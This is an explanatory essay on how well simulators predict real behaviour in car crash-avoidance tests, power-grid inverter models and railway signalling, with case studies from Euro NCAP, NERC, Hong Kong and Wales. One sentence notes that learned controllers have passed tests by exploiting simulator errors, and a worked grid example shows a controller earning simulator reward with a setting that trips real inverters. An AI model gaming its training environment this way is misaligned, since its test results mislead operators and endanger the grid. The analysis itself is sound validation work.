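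Random selection still makes these tests much more informative than 12 tests chosen by the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes its predictions before it learns which cells Euro NCAP will test, so it can't adjust its simulation to fit them.

### Where the agreement stops

Manufacturers may assume perfect perception in their simulations. The simulated car then never misses an object, and registers each one as soon as it would be in view of the sensors and classified. For many cars, this leaves out the learned part of the system, the neural network that recognises pedestrians and vehicles. The real car in the paired test uses its own cameras, so if it recognises the dummy late, it will brake late, and the real and simulated results may differ. But this checks perception only for a standard dummy on a test track.

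Euro NCAP doesn't accept simulation for rain, glare and unusual clothing. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026, revised July 2026) requires manufacturers to support claims about these conditions with data from real driving. It also sets the number of random physical tests at three to five per scenario in the standard range of conditions and two in the extended range, which has more demanding speeds and impact points.

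In the extended range, the simulation only has to meet the limit on the deceleration curve. Euro NCAP shifts the simulated and measured curves before scoring so that braking starts at the same moment in both. A simulation that brakes half a second too early can therefore get a perfect score, even though a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time. The separate check of the predicted colour would catch the early braking if it changed the impact speed enough.

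The evidence is weakest for head-on collisions. They are too dangerous for the laboratory's equipment, so manufacturers can support their claims with simulations or their own track tests. Head-on scenarios belong to the longitudinal group, for which the manufacturer's own comparison only has to cover a car approaching a stationary one at up to 50 km/h. Euro NCAP's random tests add moving and braking vehicles ahead, but normally no oncoming ones. When two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, the gap closes twice as fast as when one is stationary, so the system has to recognise the danger from much further away. Euro NCAP keeps the right to test such a case physically.

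Even within a tested scenario, performance can change abruptly between similar conditions. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe tests in which small changes to a simple scene, such as adding traffic cones beside the road or a parked car, greatly reduced the braking performance of some cars that had scored well without them. If the cones caused camera detection errors, a simulation with perfect perception wouldn't show this effect. It could match the track results in every standard test condition and still mispredict how the car would brake on an ordinary street.

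Euro NCAP has responded by testing a wider range of conditions. Its scenario with a braking car ahead used to have four test cases and now covers eleven speed combinations and seven impact points, which gives up to 77 cells. The laboratory normally tests five of them. The wider range makes it harder for manufacturers to tune a car to a few known tests, but it also makes the rating depend more on predictions.

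### Variation in the track tests themselves

If the same track test gives different results on different runs, even a perfect simulator will sometimes disagree with it. Daimler Truck examined this problem with production driver-assistance software, which the company doesn't describe as using machine learning. In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues compared several track runs of each test with only one simulated run, because the simulation varied very little between runs.

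In the first test, a truck drove towards a stationary car at motorway speed five times on the track. The pass/fail results, such as whether the truck avoided a collision and whether it braked fully, were the same in all five runs and in the simulated run. But when the team also compared the truck's path, speed and heading, the simulation matched only three of the five runs.

In the second test, the truck turned right across a pedestrian's path. The simulation matched two of the three track runs. In the third run, the real truck didn't brake by itself and the driver had to step in. With only one run for comparison, the team would have either concluded that the simulation was wrong or missed the fact that the real system sometimes failed to brake, depending on the run.

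Reisgys and colleagues used the variation between track runs to set their tolerances. They measured how much each pair of runs differed and calculated a limit that should, with 95% confidence, cover 95% of such differences. To pass, a simulation has to be about as close to a track run as the track runs are to one another.

The drawback is that fewer repeats give looser limits, so a manufacturer could make the test easier to pass by doing very few. Five runs provide ten differences, and the usual formula for normally distributed values puts the limit 2.9 standard deviations above their average. Three runs provide only three differences, which raises the figure to 7.7 standard deviations. The team's limit on the path was 2.4 for the motorway test and 6.7 for the turning test, although the run in which the driver intervened probably contributed to that.

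The team also simulated the motorway test with a deliberate error in the measured distance to the car ahead. The truck braked too early but avoided the collision, and every pass/fail result still matched all five track runs. Only the comparison of the truck's movements exposed the error. The same sensor error could cause unnecessary braking in traffic.

Euro NCAP allows for track variation in a different way. If a car doesn't achieve its predicted colour, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. A car that achieves the predicted result in a share r of runs therefore passes with probability

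r + (1 − r)r².

A car that brakes as predicted 80% of the time (r = 0.8) has a 93% chance of passing the test, and one that does so only half the time (r = 0.5) still has a 63% chance.

### Simulated and real runs of the same tests

Fewer studies have compared simulation and reality for complete driving systems that include learned perception. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Of 1,294 simulated versions with different timings, about 2% were unsafe, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian.

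The researchers picked seven of the versions and ran them 23 times in total with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a closed site in California. Setting up took eight people half a day, and the runs took another half-day.

| Simulated result | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (five versions, 15 runs) | 14 | 1 |
| Unsafe (two versions, 8 runs) | 3 | 5 |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases, since five of the eight runs it predicted would be unsafe were unsafe in reality, and one ended in a collision. It was much less accurate about distances. In one version, the simulated car came no closer than 4.8 m to the pedestrian, but the real car's closest approach varied from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. Only one run that the simulator predicted would be safe was unsafe, with a real distance of 1.9 m instead of the predicted 5.9 m. The other two runs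 of that version were safe.

Some of this variation came from the test equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To reduce this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings. On average, the simulated paths still differed from the real one 3.5 to 6.4 times as much as from one another, so the simulator itself was at least partly wrong, possibly because it didn't model the slight uphill slope properly.

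The team also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software switched between giving way and going ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which a simulation with perfect perception could not have predicted.

Researchers can test more cheaply with small-scale cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 model car on an 11 m track and a simulated copy of both. Three types of neural network steered the car from its camera images. All of them could drive 50 laps without leaving the track, so the team made the task harder by adding blur, noise, fog and other distortions to the images.

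Of 285 such tests, 165 had equally severe results in both settings. The physical car did worse in 76 and the simulated car in 44, so the simulator underestimated severity more often than it overestimated it. The paper also analyses 86 tests that the simulated car completed without leaving the track. The physical car left the track in 25 of them, or 29%.

Deliberate attacks gave the opposite result. The researchers calculated small changes to the images that would make a network steer the wrong way. The simulated car did worse than the physical car in 16 of 36 tests, and the results were equal in the other 20. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images disrupts such attacks. A simulator can thus underestimate the effect of one kind of disturbance and overestimate that of another, and a single agreement figure would not show this.

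The team trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, so each pair of tests differs in both controller and setting. The study therefore can't show how a network trained in simulation would drive the physical car, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

The steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and on the physical car, but the physical car drove a less smooth path. Possible reasons include noisier images and the delay before the steering mechanism responded. Testers therefore need to compare the car's movements as well as the network's output.

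Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which of the 86 successful simulations would fail in reality. They ran each network several times on the same image with some of its units switched off at random, and used the spread of its outputs to measure its uncertainty. Testing only the more uncertain cases would have avoided 44 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the four missed failures as a 5% loss, which is their share of all 86 tests, but they make up 16% of the real failures.

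Results like these suggest that testers should decide for each scenario whether simulation can replace a physical test. Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026), in *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, propose this for driver-assistance systems. They compared braking response, distance to other vehicles and sideways movement in simulation and on a proving ground, and consider simulated and physical tests interchangeable for some scenarios.

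### When two simulators disagree

Running the same tests in a second simulator is much cheaper than using a track. Stocco and colleagues cite a study by Borg and colleagues that found low agreement between two driving simulators but did not compare either with a real car. The motorway and power-plant controllers described earlier also changed rank when researchers tested them in a second simulator.

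When two simulators give opposite pass/fail results for the same test, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree in 30% of tests, at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Agreement between two simulators does not guarantee that their result is correct, because both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose each misses 20% of real failures. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of failures. But if they use the same incorrect map or the same flawed model of wet-road braking, both could miss up to 20%. Stocco and colleagues recommend using several simulators with different strengths. To benefit from this, a tester would need to find out which maps, vehicle models and data the simulators share.

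A second simulator is also a good way to choose physical tests. Cases where the two simulators disagree are likely to reveal an error in at least one of them, so a few track runs on those cases can be more useful than many on cases where both predict an easy stop. Those runs are not a random sample, so the tester can't use their results to estimate overall accuracy.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

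Paired tests can also correct a simulated result. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 1,000 braking tests and gets an average impact speed of 2.0 m/s. It then repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, on a track. The impact speed for those 20 averages 2.9 m/s on the track and 2.3 m/s in simulation, a difference of 0.6 m/s. Adding this difference to the simulated average for all 1,000 tests gives an estimated real average of 2.6 m/s.

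This is better than simply using the track average of 2.9 m/s, because the 20 tests happened to be harder than usual. The simulator shows this even though its impact speeds are too low. In symbols, let Y be the real result of a test and X its simulated result. The estimate is

average of X over all simulated tests + average of (Y − X) over the pairs.

On average over many random selections, the simulator's error cancels out. The estimate can still be imprecise if Y − X varies a lot from test to test. In that case it helps to give the simulation a weight w:

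estimate = Ȳ + w(X̄_all − X̄_pairs),

where Ȳ is the real average, X̄_all is the simulated average over all tests and X̄_pairs is the simulated average over the pairs. With w = 1, this is the same as the first formula. With w = 0, it ignores the simulation.

Let σ_X and σ_Y be the standard deviations of the simulated and real results, ρ their correlation and n the number of pairs. If there are so many simulated tests that X̄_all has almost no random error, the variance of the estimate is

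(σ_Y² + w²σ_X² − 2wρσ_Xσ_Y)/n.

This is smallest when w = ρσ_Y/σ_X. Substituting that value gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n.

The track average alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the best weight multiplies this variance by 1 − ρ². The table shows the effect for different correlations. The full-weight column assumes that the simulated and real results have the same spread.

| Correlation | Variance left with the best weight | Variance left with full weight | 20 track tests are worth |
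|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% | 105 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 60% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% | 27 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 140% | 22 |

With the best weight (last column), the manufacturer needs about a fifth as many track tests for the same precision when the correlation is 0.9, but still needs three quarters as many when it is 0.5. Below 0.5, adding the full correction is worse than ignoring the simulation.

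Differences between repeats of the same track test limit how far the method can reduce the number of track tests. If these differences account for 30% of the variance in track results, no simulator can predict that part. The squared correlation then can't exceed 0.7, and the method can reduce the number of tests by a factor of at most 3.3. Estimating the best weight from the same 20 pairs also introduces a small bias, which the manufacturer can avoid by fixing the weight in advance from earlier tests.

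### Why rare failures are harder

For rare failures, each test result is simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let p be the real failure rate, q the simulated failure rate and a the probability that a test fails in both settings. The correlation is

ρ = (a − pq)/√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If p and q are small, this gives approximately

ρ² ≈ (a/p) × (a/q).

The first factor is the share of real failures that the simulator predicts, and the second is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. Both have to be 90% to reach a correlation of 0.9. The simulator's correct predictions of success, which make up nearly all the tests, add almost nothing to the correlation.

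The experiment by Fremont and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Across the 23 track runs, the correlation between simulated and real safety was 0.61, which would reduce the variance by 37%. But the team deliberately included many dangerous cases. In the full set of simulations, only about 2% were unsafe. If the track results held for all of them, 10,000 random runs would look like this:

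| Simulated result | Runs | Unsafe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 200 | 125 |
| Safe | 9,800 | 653 |

The simulator would predict only 125 of the 778 unsafe runs, missing the other 653. The correlation would fall to 0.29, and the saving to about 9%. The figure of 653 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 track runs that the simulator had predicted would be safe came from versions close to the danger zone. The other five came from clearly safe versions and had no failures, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so it doesn't show how much too high the figure is.

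The method can also appear more precise than it is when failures are very rare. Suppose the real failure rate is one in 10,000 and a tester runs 100 random pairs. There is a 99% chance that the real system passes every test, and the simulated system will probably pass them all too. If it does, every paired difference is zero, so the combined estimate equals the simulated failure rate and the usual formula gives the correction zero random error. By the rule of three, however, the simulator and reality could disagree in up to 3% of tests, which is 300 times the real failure rate.

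Importance sampling runs more of the paired tests in conditions that are dangerous in simulation, which helps testers find out how many simulated failures are real. It is much less useful for finding failures that the simulator misses, because these are scattered among the many tests it predicts will be safe.

Testers can get more information from each pair by comparing a quantity such as the closest distance to the pedestrian. The run with a real distance of 1.9 m and a simulated distance of 5.9 m reveals a serious error even though nobody would have been hit. To estimate a collision rate from such distances, testers have to assume how often a near miss becomes a collision, and only actual collisions can confirm that assumption.

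## Grid cases in which the models were wrong

Paired tests like Euro NCAP's are rarely possible on a power grid, because engineers would have to short-circuit a high-voltage line on purpose. Instead, they usually have to wait for a fault and then compare the plants' behaviour with the models' predictions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grids, has analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar, wind and battery plants unexpectedly cut their output. These cuts totalled nearly 15,000 MW, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024 (NERC, 2025). Planning studies had not predicted the major events, and according to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), its own later studies could not reproduce them.

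As far as anyone has reported, conventional software controlled all of these plants. But a developer would train and test a learned controller for the high-voltage grid on the same kinds of model.

### Odessa, May 2021

On 9 May 2021, a short circuit near Odessa in west Texas briefly pulled down the grid voltage. Grids are built to survive such faults, but solar plants up to 200 miles away cut their output by a total of 1,112 MW. NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* records a smaller loss of solar output on 26 June.

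An inverter has to feed in its current in time with the grid's voltage wave. It does this with a phase-locked loop, which continually compares the inverter's timing with the measured voltage and corrects the difference. A fault can shift the wave abruptly. NERC (2021) traced losses of 239 MW and 150 MW at two plants to a function in one manufacturer's inverters. By default, the function shut the inverter down when the voltage's phase angle shifted by 10 degrees, or less than half a millisecond on a 60 Hz grid.

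*Large Angle Deviation in Grid-Following IBRs Upon Grid Voltage Dip*, a journal article on the Odessa trips, examines how such a distant fault could shift the angle so far. A simplified calculation shows one way. Suppose that an inverter sends a current I through a line of reactance X to a strong grid with voltage E, and keeps the current in phase with the voltage at its own terminals. The terminal voltage then leads the grid voltage by an angle δ, where

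sin δ = XI/E.

Let XI be 0.3 in units of the nominal voltage. With E at its normal value of 1, δ is 17.5°. If the fault lowers E to 0.6 and the inverter keeps sending the same current, δ rises to 30°, a shift of 12.5°, which is enough to shut the inverter down. A dip to 0.7 would shift δ by only 7.9°, and the inverter would stay on.

The inverters apparently didn't need this function, because the manufacturer was already shipping new ones with it disabled. The manufacturer removed it from existing plants only if their owners asked.

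PRC-024, the reliability standard in force at the time, dealt with voltage and frequency protection. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* (2021) lists several causes of widespread tripping that the standard did not cover, including loss of synchronism in the phase-locked loop, overvoltage protection that acts in less than one cycle, and reverse current on an inverter's direct-current side. A plant could therefore comply with PRC-024 and still disconnect during an ordinary fault. Some plant owners also misread the standard and added voltage and frequency trips that their plants didn't seem to need.

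### The same plants a year later

Another fault near Odessa in June 2022 caused a larger loss. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2022), counted 1,709 MW of lost solar output at 14 sites, excluding any that returned within a second of the fault clearing. Nine of those sites had lost output in May 2021 as well. A gas-fired plant near the Rio Grande Valley also lost about 309 MW, so the problem wasn't confined to inverters.

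ERCOT's Plant B, one of the repeat cases, shows why engineers can't fix a model just by adding the cause of the last failure. In 2021, the plant lost 150 MW when its phase-locked loops lost synchronism, and engineers disabled that trip function. In 2022, it lost 133 MW because of a different function, which reacts to a jump in the voltage's phase. Engineers then disabled that function too, raised the voltage thresholds and reduced the k-factor, a gain that sets how much extra reactive current the inverter supplies for a given voltage dip. The same update (ERCOT, 2022) lists two other plants that lost 176 MW and 259 MW to overcurrent protection.

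Once one protection has shut an inverter down, engineers cannot tell from that event whether another would have acted a few milliseconds later. After 2021, an engineer could have added the phase-locked loop's trip function to Plant B's model and matched the recorded event perfectly. But with that function disabled, as it was on site, the corrected model would still have wrongly predicted that the plant would stay connected in 2022.

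### What the models could represent

Planners mostly use positive-sequence models, which treat the grid's three phases as one balanced set and describe each voltage by a single size and angle. These models are fast enough to simulate an entire interconnection, a large network whose generators all run in step. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models simulate the voltage and current waves themselves, typically in steps of microseconds. Unlike positive-sequence models, they can represent a one-millisecond overvoltage that trips an inverter.

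Even an EMT model can recreate a trip only if it includes the protection that caused it. Quint (2022), in *IBR Modeling Update*, compares what the models can recreate with what they did recreate for Odessa. Two of the seven entries under "can" are "yes". None of the entries under "do" is "yes", though two are question marks. Shattuck writes in *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that no model of either type recreated how its plant behaved in the 2022 disturbance. Quint and Shattuck both worked at NERC, but Quint's question marks suggest that the evidence was less clear for some models than Shattuck implies.

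Quint also describes a more successful case, at a new wind plant. Output fell to zero after a fault cleared and then recovered slowly. The plant's EMT study had shown a similar recovery, but in the positive-sequence study the output returned almost instantly. A tester with only the positive-sequence study would have expected hardly any disturbance.

### What NERC found when it checked the settings

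In 2024, NERC asked plant owners which settings their equipment used. For 150 plants, it compared the answers with the owners' model files and with the interconnection-wide models that planners rely on. The table shows how often the values matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Owner's file and interconnection-wide model | Field and interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
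| Gain when frequency is too high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Gain when frequency is too low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| High-frequency deadband | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Low-frequency deadband | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because two sources will often match by chance on a setting with only two possible values. If each source listed the setting as "on" for a random 85% of plants, the two would agree about 75% of the time.

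The gain determines how much a plant responds. Suppose a 100 MW solar plant has a gain of 20 and ignores deviations of up to 0.036 Hz, its deadband. If the frequency rises from 60 to 60.3 Hz, the plant should reduce its output by

100 MW × 20 × (0.3 − 0.036)/60 = 8.8 MW.

A model with the response switched on but the gain set to zero would match the plant in the first row of the table and would not reduce its output.

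Owners also typed their model values into a worksheet. For the low-voltage setting, the worksheet matched the model file in 93% of cases, but the worksheet matched the field setting in only 35% of cases and the file matched it in only 38%. A reviewer who compared only the worksheet and the model file would have found few discrepancies.

NERC based these percentages on a comparison between the models and the settings that owners reported, so they are not error rates for the models. Many owners struggled to find even basic information or relied on manufacturers and consultants to supply it, so some mismatches may be mistakes in the worksheet. The table also counts tiny and large differences equally. Still, a planner who finds two different values for a setting can't tell which to simulate.

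NERC also found that 66% of the protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability. A plant with such settings may disconnect during a disturbance that its equipment could survive. A model based on the manufacturer's data sheet would overestimate the plant's ability to stay connected, even if the data sheet is accurate.

### How wrong models get approved

Some of the wrong models were deliberate choices. In one of Quint's examples, a site had problems with voltage trips. The manufacturer reproduced them in simulation, fixed them by adding limits to the control software and gave the developer verified models of the site. The developer instead submitted a generic model from a standard library. The generic model was easier to get approved, and the explanation given was "we need to start producing MWs to make money".

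In another case, verified models were available, but the developer submitted a generic one with "best guess" settings because the planner's template used generic models as its examples. A third developer knowingly submitted a generic model that looked good enough to pass.

The approval process rewarded this behaviour. Planners need to check separately whether a model matches the equipment and whether the modelled plant performs acceptably. Quint complains that the industry mixes the two checks. As a result, a developer whose plant performs poorly can fail with an accurate model but pass with an inaccurate one.

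Field tests did not necessarily catch the difference. Some tests change the voltage or frequency slightly and compare the real response with the model's. A small change doesn't activate the functions that handle serious faults, so a model can fit the test closely even if those functions are missing or wrong. Quint warns that default settings are widespread and that some owners had adjusted their models just to fit these tests.

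A model that was accurate when the plant opened can become outdated. Engineers change settings on site, as they did at Plant B, and the planner may never receive the new values. Installing new firmware, the software built into the equipment, can also reset control settings to factory defaults. In its 2025 alert, NERC asks owners to guard against such resets and to track firmware versions in both the equipment and the model. An inverter on a test rig needs the same firmware and settings as the inverters on site.

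### Blackouts in 1996 and 2025

The problem predates large solar plants and has also occurred on a grid with only conventional equipment. On 10 August 1996, growing power oscillations split the western North American grid into islands and cut off millions of customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt simulated the event with the standard planning models, but the simulated oscillations died away. They could reproduce the growing oscillations only after changing several parts of the model, including how it represented customers' demand and a long direct-current link.

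The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 provides less evidence about models. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, mostly related to voltage control. Its recommendations on oscillations include modelling, as well as damping, monitoring and detection. The panel also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. A simulator that assumed the required settings could therefore have been wrong about when generators would disconnect. The panel attributed none of the causes to a learned controller.

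### What a learned controller could pick up from such models

Suppose that the solar plant's voltage controller from the earlier examples also acts during faults and chooses the k-factor. Before the fault, the inverter carries 95% of its rated current, all of it delivering real power. The voltage then falls by 30% of nominal, so the controller adds reactive current equal to 0.3k times the rated current. The total is

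√(0.95² + (0.3k)²).

With k = 2, the current is 1.12 times its rated value, and with k = 3 it is 1.31 times. Suppose the real inverter shuts down at 1.25 times its rated current, but the model has no overcurrent protection. (These values are invented.) In the simulator, k = 3 supports the voltage better and earns a higher reward. On the real grid, k = 3 causes the plant to shut down, so it provides no support.

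The controller would also pass a test on the same simulator, and a runtime safety filter using the same model would allow the fatal command.

An agent that manages a whole transmission network must handle faults that affect many plants at once. N-1 security covers the loss of only one component, but in June 2022 a single fault led 14 solar sites to reduce their output together. A training simulator that disconnects plants independently would almost never produce such an event. If each of the 14 plants had a 5% chance of tripping during a fault, all of them would trip together less than once in a billion billion faults. The real plants tripped together because the same fault reached all of them and some had similar protection.

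The extra loss also leaves less time to respond. Just after a loss of ΔP megawatts, a 60 Hz grid's frequency falls at a rate of

60 × ΔP/(2K) hertz per second,

where K is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. Take K = 150,000 as an example. If a fault disconnects a 500 MW gas plant, the frequency initially falls by 0.1 Hz per second. If 1,700 MW of solar output goes too, it falls by 0.44 Hz per second. Suppose that automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would get there in seven seconds in the first case and 1.6 seconds in the second. An agent trained only on the first case could learn to rely on cheap reserves that take five seconds to respond.

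Developers can reduce some of these risks by varying the model during training, particularly the frequency gains and voltage thresholds, which often disagreed in the audit. Varying existing settings doesn't add a missing trip function, so developers would also have to add invented trips, for example by sometimes disconnecting all inverters of one make when the phase angle shifts. The agent would probably become more cautious and more expensive to run, and someone would have to decide how often the invented trips should occur.

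Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a correction to the model from measurements, but this would help less with rare faults. A plant may operate for years before a nearby fault reveals one of its protections, and its engineers may then change the settings, as they did at Plant B.

Testing real equipment has a clear advantage here, because a real inverter includes its protection functions even if nobody modeled them. A power hardware-in-the-loop test with a phase jump of more than 10 degrees could have exposed the function that tripped plants in 2021, if the rig's own instability didn't trip the inverter first. Quint recommends using factory tests and hardware-in-the-loop results to check models. However, a laboratory can test only a few types of inverter, and its engineers have to think of including a phase jump, because a test that only lowered the voltage might have missed the problem.

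### From advice to binding standards

NERC at first relied mainly on guidelines. In 2021 its working group reported that the industry knew the guidelines well but was not fully adopting them, and that the guidelines already covered most causes of the solar losses. The group supported a new standard that would judge plants on whether they stay connected through disturbances, not only on how owners set their protection.

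In May 2025, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Among other things, the alert urges the following:

- Planners should obtain reports that compare each model with measurements from the actual product, and check that the model's settings match those on site.
- Planners and transmission owners should compare the models of existing plants with the plants' performance in the field.
- Plant owners should check the effects of a change in the model before making it on site, and tell planners about it.

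Companies had to answer NERC's questions by 18 August 2025, but the alert carried no penalties for failing to take the recommended actions.

Binding requirements have followed more slowly. In 2023, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants in three stages, covering performance, then data and model validation, then planning and operational studies. The last stage was due in November 2026. In July 2025, FERC approved PRC-029, which requires these plants to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances.

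If plants behaved better, the existing models would be less misleading, but the grid would also differ from the one on which a learned controller had trained. Suppose an agent learned to hold extra reserves because its simulator included the Odessa trips. Once the plants are fixed, those reserves may be unnecessary, but the agent would need them again if a later firmware update restored the old trip settings. Its operator would have to know about software changes at other companies' plants to decide when to repeat the tests.

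## Rail and road cases in which the tests missed the failure

In the grid cases, the models' predictions were wrong. Tests of railways and cars have also missed failures for other reasons. In Hong Kong, nobody simulated the situation that later caused a collision. On a railway in Wales, the tests left out a fault that disabled both a safety function and the check on it. Volkswagen's engine software behaved differently on the test rig than on the road. All three cases involve conventional software, but learned controllers have also passed tests by exploiting errors in the simulator they were trained in.

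### The untested backup in Hong Kong

At 2.44 am on 18 March 2019, two empty trains collided outside Central station on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan Line. The operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new signalling system from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that service between Central and the next station stopped for two days.

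*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety, traces the collision to a backup computer. Each zone had three computers that could control the trains. Computer A normally controlled them. Computer B always held the same data as A and could take over immediately. Computer C received only some of the data and took over if both A and B failed.

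C received less data because, if A passed corrupted data to both backups, the same error could stop all three computers. According to the report of MTR's investigation panel, attached to the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019), C originally received all the data. In July 2017, the contractor changed the software to withhold some of it, so C had to rebuild that data itself after taking over.

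The missing data included the conflict zones, which are places where tracks cross or join and only one train is allowed at a time. Because of a programming error, C never ran the routine that rebuilds this data, so it had no record that the crossover outside Central was a conflict zone. The software also allowed C to take control without the data.

On the night of the collision, staff shut down A and B at about 2:34 am to rehearse a double failure. C took over and stopped all the trains, as intended. A controller in the operations centre then restarted them one by one. One train got a route out of Central over the crossover. At 2:43:53, the controller let a waiting train use an empty platform at Central, and eight seconds later C gave it a route over the same crossover. Its driver saw the other train and pressed the emergency button, but the trains collided while travelling at 19 and 31 km/h.

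Six weeks earlier, MTR Corporation's *Progress on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2019) had reported more than 10,000 software tests and more than 10,000 km of test runs on the line. The contractor had also tested the switch from computers A and B to computer C, but it had not repeated its other simulations on C, because all three had the same hardware and software. EMSD found no full simulation of conflicting routes with C in control, either before installation or during on-site tests. EMSD concluded in its English statement that the contractor had not carried out simulation tests "to the maximum extent possible" before the site tests.

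Nobody had run this case on the simulator before the collision, so the simulator had not given a false result. Afterwards, investigators ran the same software in the same situation on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the software again allowed both trains onto the crossover.

Tests on the track also missed the fault. From October 2018, the contractor allowed switchovers to C with any number of trains on the line. MTR's panel noted that the fault could have appeared in any later test with C in control, if two trains had needed the same crossover at the right moment.

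The software apparently failed every time C was in charge and two trains requested conflicting routes, however many other tests it had passed. Testers could have checked for this directly with a short test, by shutting down A and B, requesting two routes over one crossover, and checking that C refused the second.

The contractor probably left this test out because its design documents listed some of the data that C would no longer receive but didn't mention the conflict zones. Engineers who planned tests from the documents therefore had no reason to check the zones. The panel found that the contractor had completed the simulations its documents required, though it thought the contractor should have added more scenarios. EMSD went further, arguing that such an unusual design needed the fullest possible simulation, whatever the documents required.

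MTR's independent safety assessor had given more general warnings in February and again in early March, calling the likelihood of an unsafe event unacceptably high because of weaknesses in how the contractor developed its software. MTR postponed the opening but continued the rehearsals. The assessor's job covered only the safety of passenger service, and experts hired by EMSD found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop testing.

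A learned controller can have a similar problem with its backup. Some neural networks carry memory from one decision to the next. If a backup has the same weights but starts with an empty memory, it may act differently from the network it replaces. Testing only the main network wouldn't reveal this.

The government later said the line would open with computers A and B only, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). In February 2026, MTR announced that the new system would start on 15 March, almost eight years after the original target. The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15* reports that MTR had by then run large-scale simulations and that every train had covered at least 200 km under the new system.

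### The speed limits that vanished in Wales

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, drivers get their speed limits from a screen in the cab instead of lineside signs. On 20 October 2017, a train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near a level crossing at about 80 km/h because the restriction was missing from the screen. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the conventional signalling software lost the restriction.

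Nobody was hurt, but people at the crossing relied on the restriction to give them enough time to see a train coming. If they can see 150 m along the track, for example, they have 18 seconds to cross before a train at 30 km/h arrives, but less than 7 if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

The computer that sends limits to the trains had restarted automatically the night before, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, so a second computer, which also ran the signallers' display, had to send them again. After each restart, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the display with a printed list before they let trains run.

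This check was supposed to catch a failed upload. But one part of the second computer's program, called a thread, handled both the upload and the display updates. When the thread failed, no restrictions reached the first computer, and the display kept showing the ones from before the restart. These restrictions matched the printed list, so the signallers allowed trains to run. Three trains passed before the driver of the fourth reported a problem.

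The shared thread made the check almost worthless against this fault. Suppose the upload fails after one restart in 1,000, and the display independently hides one failed upload in 1,000. Trains would then run without their restrictions after one restart in a million. If the same fault causes both failures, they would do so after one restart in 1,000. (These rates are invented.)

The designers wrote a safety requirement that the display must always match the data in the computer that controls the trains, and assigned it to validation test 27. RAIB found that test 27 would not have shown that the software met this requirement, or that signallers would get a warning if the software failed. The requirements also never stated that the upload and the display needed separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote the requirements and a team in Spain built the software, so the Spanish team probably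 didn't know that the paths had to be separate.

The line's service record was not strong evidence either. At 10 to 12 restarts a year, the system had restarted roughly 70 times since it fully opened in 2011. Even if every earlier upload had worked, by the rule of three the failure rate could still have been about 4%. Nobody can be sure they all worked, because the display would have looked normal after this kind of failure.

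After the incident, the manufacturer built a replica of the system in a laboratory in France. Corrupted data in the second computer's database could stop the thread in this replica and produce the same failure. RAIB considers this the probable cause but can't confirm it, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring the service.

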